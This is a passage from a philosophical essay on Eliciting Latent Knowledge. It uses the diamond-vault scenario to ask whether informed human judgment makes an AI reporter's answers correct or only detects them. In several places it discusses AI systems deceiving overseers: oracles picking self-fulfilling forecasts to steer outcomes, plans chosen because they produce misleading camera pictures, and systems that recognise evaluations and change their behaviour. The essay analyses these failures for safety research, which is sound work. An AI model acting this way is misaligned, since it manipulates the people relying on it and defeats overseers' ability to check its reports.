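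Heitzig is more concerned about questions with several self-consistent answers. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. Announcing 10% would make the true chance 10%, and announcing 90% would make it 90%. Announcing 80% would also be self-consistent, but unstable. An oracle that picks one of these answers is making a decision about her company, and a capable system could learn to pick answers that lead to outcomes it prefers. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. Whichever part of the set a reader acts on, the resulting chance must belong to the set, and every member of the set must result from acting on some part of it. He proves that there is always a smallest such set, which leaves the oracle no choice to make. If the answer has no influence on the outcome, the set contains only the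 ordinary forecast. The smallest set may omit some self-consistent answers, and he gives a wider version that includes them all.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, let their predictor forecast the effects of its own answers but never reward it for those effects in training. A separate layer of code withholds an answer if the predictor forecasts that releasing it would raise the risk of certain harms too much compared with staying silent. This design is meant to stop the predictor from steering people, but if two answers are both self-consistent, it doesn't make either one more correct.

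The reporter's answers can also change the facts at issue in the earlier questions. Suppose the overseer asks what has happened to the camera, and the reporter replies, "Someone has tampered with it, and no overseer knows." If she believes this, it becomes false. She can avoid the problem by asking whether any overseer knew before her question, because the reporter's answer can't change that.

### Which questions matter

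Someone could accept all of this and reply that only plain questions matter, such as where the diamond is when the robber ignores overseers. Christiano and colleagues come close to this position. They thought that narrow elicitation, which covers only unambiguous questions and leaves out subtle manipulation, might be enough for safety. Overseers can also infer a lot from plain answers. For example, an overseer who believes that the diamond is safe, and then learns that it is gone, can work out that the picture misled her. And most physical facts don't depend on what anyone has studied.

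Our two questions about the diamond have the same wording. They differ only in how the robber decides, and the overseer cannot tell from the question which robber she is dealing with. Asking only plain questions therefore doesn't guarantee that the facts are independent of the judge.

Christiano and colleagues also describe the cases they most want to detect in a way that makes independence unlikely. Someone might replace people with moving pictures, or with actors who pretend to be happy, to make everything look normal. Anyone who does this has to consider what the observer can notice, and would do something else if she could notice more. The deception, and often the theft behind it, therefore depends on what she can notice.

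Even without a robber, the diamond's location can depend on what the overseer has learned, because the system chooses a plan by how its forecast looks to her. Suppose one plan guards the diamond, while another loses it but produces a slightly more reassuring picture. The system carries out the second plan for the actual overseer. If she had learned the system's concepts, she would reject that plan, the system would carry out the first, and she would truthfully say that the diamond was in the vault. The simple definition therefore again makes "yes" the correct answer when the vault is actually empty. Asking instead whether the diamond would survive a particular plan removes this dependence, but not the dependence on a robber who watches the overseer.

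Overseers may rarely need to ask explicitly about knowledge or deception, as the objection says. But this is no reason to prefer the simple definition, because the fixed-record version also gets the plain questions right whenever the record settles them. Safety depends on the questions about the careful robber, what the overseer knows and whether she is being deceived, because a reporter is most useful when somebody is exploiting what the overseer cannot see.

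Experiments could help show how often the simple definition would go wrong in practice. Researchers could build simulated vaults in which they know where the diamond is, and run the same system and the same robber with overseers of different abilities. The simple definition would be safe for that question if the diamond disappeared equally often whoever was watching, but not if better overseers lost fewer diamonds. To test the fixed-record version, the researchers could look for pairs of runs with identical records and different facts. Since nobody has learned the concepts of a highly capable predictor, they would have to begin with a simple one whose concepts people can master, and the results might not carry over to more capable ones.

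They would also have to prevent the system from recognising the test. Bengio and colleagues cite work on AI systems that detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Such a system might treat every overseer alike in the simulated vault but still take advantage of a weak one in a real vault.

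## Whether ideal judgment makes an answer correct or only detects it

Researchers who build a simulated vault know where the diamond is before any judge looks, and they would count a judge wrong for placing it elsewhere. Realists think real vaults are the same, except that nobody knows the answer in advance. They hold that the judgment of a human who had learned the AI system's concepts and studied its record would be excellent evidence of where the diamond is, but would not determine it. Christiano and colleagues seem to assume this when they say that their questions refer to "objective properties of the outside world".

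The best argument for realism is that facts explain much besides judgments. Suppose the pedestal stands on a scale, and on the night of the theft the reading drops because the diamond is gone. The diamond's absence also explains why an informed judge would say that the vault is empty, but the reading would have dropped even if there had never been any judges. If the vault's being empty consisted in what informed judges would say, what they would say would have to explain the reading, and it is hard to see how it could.

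Realism also explains why different methods agree. One investigator opens the vault and feels the pedestal, while another, in a different city, reads a copy of the predictor's internal state. If both report that the diamond is gone, the obvious explanation is that the same theft affected what each examined.

A defender of the definition can reply that she expects the same agreement, since on her view too the ideal verdict changes when someone moves the diamond. Bribing a judge changes the judge's verdict without moving the diamond, but a bribed judge is not in ideal conditions, so the definition excludes that verdict. On both views, therefore, true statements and ideal verdicts go together. The views differ on whether the truth explains the verdict or the verdict explains the truth. Socrates asked Euthyphro a parallel question about piety.

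### Johnston's missing explanation

Johnston's objection to Wright's account of red is that "the apple is red" no longer explains John's belief once we replace it with its definition. This is one use of a general argument called the missing-explanation argument. In the vault case, let E be "the vault is empty" and J be "judges who had learned the system's concepts and studied the record would judge that the vault is empty".

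1. J is true because E is true. *This is an ordinary causal explanation. The theft left traces in the record, and the judges would find them.*
2. Suppose that "E if and only if J" is a priori, as a definition should be. *Anyone who understood E could then work out, without investigating, that it goes with J.*
3. If two statements are a priori equivalent, neither can causally explain the other. *A causal explanation has to tell us something that we could not have learned from the meanings of the words.*
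4. So J is not true because E is true, which contradicts step 1.
5. So "E if and only if J" is not a priori, and J does not define E.

The argument does not count against the view that we know the biconditional only from experience, as we know that litmus paper turns red in acid. A realist can take this view of the link between informed judges' verdicts and whether a vault is empty.

Step 3 is the one to question. Suppose Karim fell asleep because he had taken a sleeping pill, and "sleeping pill" means only a pill that puts people to sleep. The explanation is thin, but it rules out that he was just tired. Similarly, suppose Ines has learned the system's concepts and judges that the vault is empty. Even given the definition, "she judges this because it is empty" rules out that she was guessing or had been bribed. Step 3 does not apply to her actual verdict, which is not a priori equivalent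 to E because she might have been careless that day.

This reply preserves the explanation of what Ines actually said, but J is about what judges in ideal conditions would say, and the definition makes J equivalent to E. If someone asks why all such judges would call the vault empty, "because it is" seems a perfectly good answer, but the defender has to deny that it explains anything. Someone who defines all truth by ideal judgment might add that ideal judges would accept step 1, which makes it true by her standard. But then those judges would have to reject step 3, and she still has to give a reason for rejecting it.

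Other philosophers have kept the explanation by changing the definition. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, accepts that Johnston refuted the usual formulation and proposes one modelled on the move from behaviourism to functionalism. Behaviourists held, roughly, that being in pain is being disposed to wince and groan. Functionalists hold that pain is the inner state that typically causes wincing and groaning, so pain can explain a groan. Similarly, redness would be whatever feature of things typically makes them look red, so a tomato could look red because it has that feature.

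Pettit's account, on which our responses fix what "red" refers to, has the same advantage. *Response-Dependence Theories* explains it with Robert Stalnaker's distinction between semantics and meta-semantics. Semantics pairs words with things in the world, and meta-semantics explains why they are paired that way. How things look to us belongs only to meta-semantics. Pettit recommends his account to anyone who wants to keep most of common sense, and the dispositional theory to anyone willing to revise it.

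If we treat "empty" in either of these ways, it picks out the condition that would lead informed judges to call a vault empty. That condition can also move a scale, which supplies the missing explanation. But the realist then has what she wanted, because the vault's condition makes the answer correct and the judges only help us identify that condition.

Not everyone thinks the original definitions need changing. Miller (1995), in *Objectivity Disfigured*, tried to deflect Johnston's argument with a series of nested dilemmas, and concluded that Johnston was still some distance from refuting the forms of antirealism he had considered. The dispute over step 3 remains open, but the argument about the scale doesn't depend on it. "The scale reads zero" is not a priori equivalent to anything about judges, so nobody can dismiss its explanation as a matter of meaning.

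### Why consult informed judges at all

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asked why a response-dependent theory should prefer ideal judges to ordinary ones. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery and mechanism, because a watch in good condition is more likely to show the right time. But suppose the time were whatever your watch showed. The watch would then be right by definition even with a dying battery, and you would have no reason to replace the battery. Enoch concluded that the natural reason for improving a judge is that she tracks something independent of her judgment, and that a theory on which her judgment creates the facts cannot use that reason.

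The vault case closely resembles this example. We want the judge to learn the system's concepts because the ordinary overseer misses the corrupted camera and says the diamond is safe. If verdicts made answers correct, her verdict would be as good as any other. We think hers is worse because she missed something that happened.

Enoch's own targets were theories of value, such as the theory that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. He argued that these theories face a dilemma. If they use people's actual desires, they give the wrong results, since a woman may desperately want to marry a man with whom she would be miserable. If they use informed desires, they do better but can't say why informed desires should count for more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends such theories and sets out the other answers that Enoch considered:

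- **Informed desires give the right results.** Enoch replied that many different theories could give the right results, so a theory needs something else in its favour.
- **We already treat informed desires as more authoritative.** Lewis had made this suggestion. When we are unsure whether we would like something, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that we do this because we ordinarily assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value for us to discover.
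- **Our ordinary idea of value is confused, and informed desire is the best replacement.** Enoch conceded that his objection doesn't refute a theory offered as a revision in this way.

Sobel noted that several of the best-known theories, including Lewis's and Railton's, were offered as revisions, so this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion. He also doubted Enoch's suspicion that philosophers had chosen the idealization to get the answers they wanted. A common complaint against full-information theories is that nobody could work out what a fully informed person would want, and a philosopher who wanted particular answers would be unlikely to choose a judge whose verdicts are so hard to predict.

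His main reply was that informing people shows them what they are choosing. Suppose we want to find out which flavour of ice cream Leila likes best. We would have her rinse her mouth between samples and make sure she is equally hungry for each one. We might also vary the order, in case the toothpaste she used that morning affects the first taste. We can see that these are good precautions without knowing her favourite, and we could even run the test blind. The precautions help her track how each flavour tastes, but her liking one best can still be what makes it her favourite.

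According to Sobel, informed desires matter because a desire based on an accurate picture is more truly a desire for its object. If Leila wants a job that she imagines as quiet and friendly, and it is neither, in one sense she wants only the job she has imagined, not the actual one. Subjectivists can therefore prefer informed desires without assuming any independent facts about what is good for her.

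Sobel also rejected Enoch's claim that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Railton had wanted a person's good to be something she would not find alien. Sobel agreed, but pointed out that people ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the desires they would form after hearing the answer seemed alien. Enoch defended his objection against this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

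Sobel's defence is convincing for ice cream because it separates the information, which is about how the flavours taste, from the response, which is a preference among them. Once Leila had an accurate impression of all the flavours, no further taste test could show that she was wrong to prefer pistachio.

The question about the diamond cannot be divided in this way. Suppose we give a judge an accurate picture of what is in the vault, as Sobel would have us do. If the picture shows whether the diamond is there, the judge only has to report it, and her response adds nothing that could make the answer correct. If the picture leaves out the diamond's location, she has to infer it and can infer wrongly. So Sobel's reason for informing judges does not help the definition on questions of plain fact, though he never claimed it would. He confined his argument to well-being and thought it extended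 to reasons for action.

A defender of the definition might give a weaker reason for consulting better-placed judges. Any account of correct judgment has to allow for mistakes, and nobody could make one if every verdict made itself correct. Better-placed judges let us say that the ordinary overseer is wrong. This explains why we need some standard beyond her actual verdict, but not why the standard should be a judge who knows more, since a judge who knows less would also sometimes disagree with her.

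### What counts as having learned the concepts

The definition of a correct answer refers to a human who has learned the system's concepts. Suppose Ana and Ben both take a course in those concepts. The predictor's internal state includes a group of numbers, K, that are high on most nights when the diamond is on its pedestal. Ana learns to read a high K as "the diamond is there". Ben learns to read it as "the camera will show a diamond", and uses other parts of the state to work out where the diamond is.

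Their teachers can examine them only on nights the teachers understand. On all of these nights, the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one, so Ana and Ben both get full marks. Then a robber corrupts the camera's memory and takes the diamond. K is high. Ana studies the record and says the diamond is in the vault, and Ben says it is gone.

If the definition requires a human who has learned the concepts *correctly*, Ben is the judge and the definition gives the right answer. But to choose Ben over Ana, we need to know that K stands for the picture, not the diamond. We were supposed to learn from the definition which translations of the system's concepts are correct, but now we must already know that to apply it.

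Wright's observer also needs the concept of blue before her judgments count, and Wright didn't think this made his account circular, so the defender can argue that requiring Ben to understand K is no worse. But many competent speakers can tell whether someone has the concept of blue by showing her ordinary blue things, and nobody can check someone's grasp of the system's concepts this way. What K stands for depends on how the predictor uses it, and a student either matches that use or doesn't. So even on this charitable reading, the judge's training succeeds by detecting a fact about the predictor.

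Instead, we could describe the training without using words such as "correctly", as Wright's demand for substantive conditions requires. We might ask for three thousand hours of study with certain tools, followed by an examination on five hundred recorded nights. Ana and Ben both meet these requirements, so the definition makes both "yes" and "no" correct. If we go by what most graduates would say, and most people read K as Ana does, the definition makes it true that the diamond is in the vault even while the robber is selling it.

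We could lengthen the course or add harder nights to the examination, and this would probably produce fewer graduates like Ana. But we would be doing so because graduates like Ana are wrong, and the definition with the original course implies that they are right.

Sobel's taste test improves the procedure without anyone knowing the result, but the same approach would not fix Ana's error. The course could let students rest, show them the nights in random order and keep the teachers' guesses out of sight, which would remove some errors. Ana's would remain because it comes from the match between K and the diamond on every night she studied. Leila's case differs because, once the toothpaste is gone, there is little left for her to be wrong about.

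The order of study could matter as well. In an earlier paper, Sobel raised a similar difficulty for full-information theories. Nobody can compare all the first kisses she might have had, because after several she can no longer experience one as someone who had never been kissed. Likewise, a student who learns the predictor's concepts for light before its concepts for objects may understand both differently from a student who learns them in the reverse order. No single person is *the* human who has learned the concepts, and specifying only a course's hours and tools doesn't settle which of these students we should ask.

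Pettit's account of how speakers choose favourable conditions gives a better idea of how people would deal with Ana and Ben's case. When speakers' impressions conflict, they discount conditions in whatever way best lets them pick out one common property. Ana and Ben both want to talk about the same diamond. If they compare notes and test some cameras, they may find that K stays high when a camera's memory fails, whatever is on the pedestal. Ana will then stop relying on K. But Pettit says there must be an objective reason for discounting one impression and keeping another. Here the reason is that K depends on the camera and can be high when the pedestal is empty, so the method works only if whether the pedestal is empty doesn't depend on what Ana and Ben think.

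Christiano and colleagues hope that people would recognise the right correspondence between the system's concepts and ours, which might "click into place" after enough study. The same choice arises here. Ana's reading of K clicked for her, so it is right if the click makes a correspondence right. If the click is only evidence, we need to know how often it misleads people. To begin to find out, researchers could write a program whose variables have meanings that only they know, let volunteers study it until some interpretation clicks, and count how often that interpretation is the intended one. The result might not carry over to a predictor that no human designed, but it would be better than trusting the feeling.

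"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its two reporters in a way that suggests the second reading. The honest translator gives what the human *should* believe, and the reporter that imitates a human gives what she *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions. The definition tries to replace "should" with "would, if she had learned the system's concepts", but requiring her to have learned them correctly brings "should" back.

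### Scoring judges against known answers

Experiments may seem able to decide whether ideal judgment makes an answer correct or only detects it. Suppose researchers simulate four hundred nights in a vault, with a theft on half of them, and the program logs where the diamond ends up each time. One group of judges studies only the predictor's record and says whether the diamond is still there. A second group does so with an AI assistant that points out suspicious parts of the record and answers questions. Suppose the first group judges 62% of the nights correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and the second group judges 81% correctly.

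These invented figures would be a good reason to give judges the assistant, but the researchers can calculate them only because the log records where the diamond was. If a correct answer were whatever assisted judges say, the second group's majority verdicts would score 100% without anyone checking the log.

The defender of the definition can accept the 81% too. She can say that people who read the log are better placed than the assisted judges, so the score measures how closely ordinary judges approach ideal ones. The realist says that the log is right because the program put the diamond there. Both expect the same scores from every such experiment. Such a study can show how well judges detect the answer under certain conditions, but it can't show whether ideal judgment makes the answer correct.

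It can also show whether agreement among informed judges is a sign that they are right. Suppose the assistant misreads a pattern in the record and the judges believe the assistant. They might then agree with each other more often than judges without an assistant and still be wrong more often. Researchers could detect this only by checking the judgments against an independent answer, so they should report accuracy and agreement separately.

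Shared mistakes also limit what we gain by asking more judges. Suppose each of three judges has a 10% chance of being wrong about a night. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is

*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,*

or 2.8%. If all their mistakes come from something they learned on the same course, they go wrong together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. A hundred graduates of that course would do no better than one.

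The view developers take affects what they have to check. If informed judgment made answers correct, developers who used graduates to label training examples would only have to check that the conditions held, for example that each graduate had finished the course and wasn't tired. If it only detects correct answers, they also have to check the labels. They could sometimes open the vault and look, mix in nights whose outcome they know without telling the graduates which ones, or compare graduates of courses that use different methods. Errors that survive these checks go into the training data, where they favour a reporter that copies them.

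Checks can fail too. Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras to the vault is worth doing, but they don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past all of them. The same is true of checks on judges. A system that can deceive a graduate may also deceive whoever opens the vault, and checks on nights that people understand provide little evidence about nights that nobody does. This is a reason to trust the labels less on such nights, but it doesn't make them correct.

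Experiments on accuracy cannot separate the two views, so we have to ask, for each type of question, what an informed judge could still get wrong. One way is to tell her everything relevant that we can say without using the disputed word. Suppose we tell Ana where every atom in the vault is, and she still says that the diamond is on the pedestal when nothing is there. She has made a mistake that we can point out to her, so judgment detects the answer to questions like this.

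Now suppose that a machine takes the diamond apart and builds a diamond from the same atoms. Ana and Ben know the history of every atom. Ana says the original diamond is still in the vault, and Ben says it has been replaced by a copy. If one of them changes their mind after learning more about the machine, there was something left to detect. If no further information would move either of them, it is hard to say what mistake either could be making. Informed judgment might then settle what we should call the diamond, much as Leila's preference settles which flavour is her favourite. Persistent disagreement doesn't prove this, since both of them may have overlooked the same fact.
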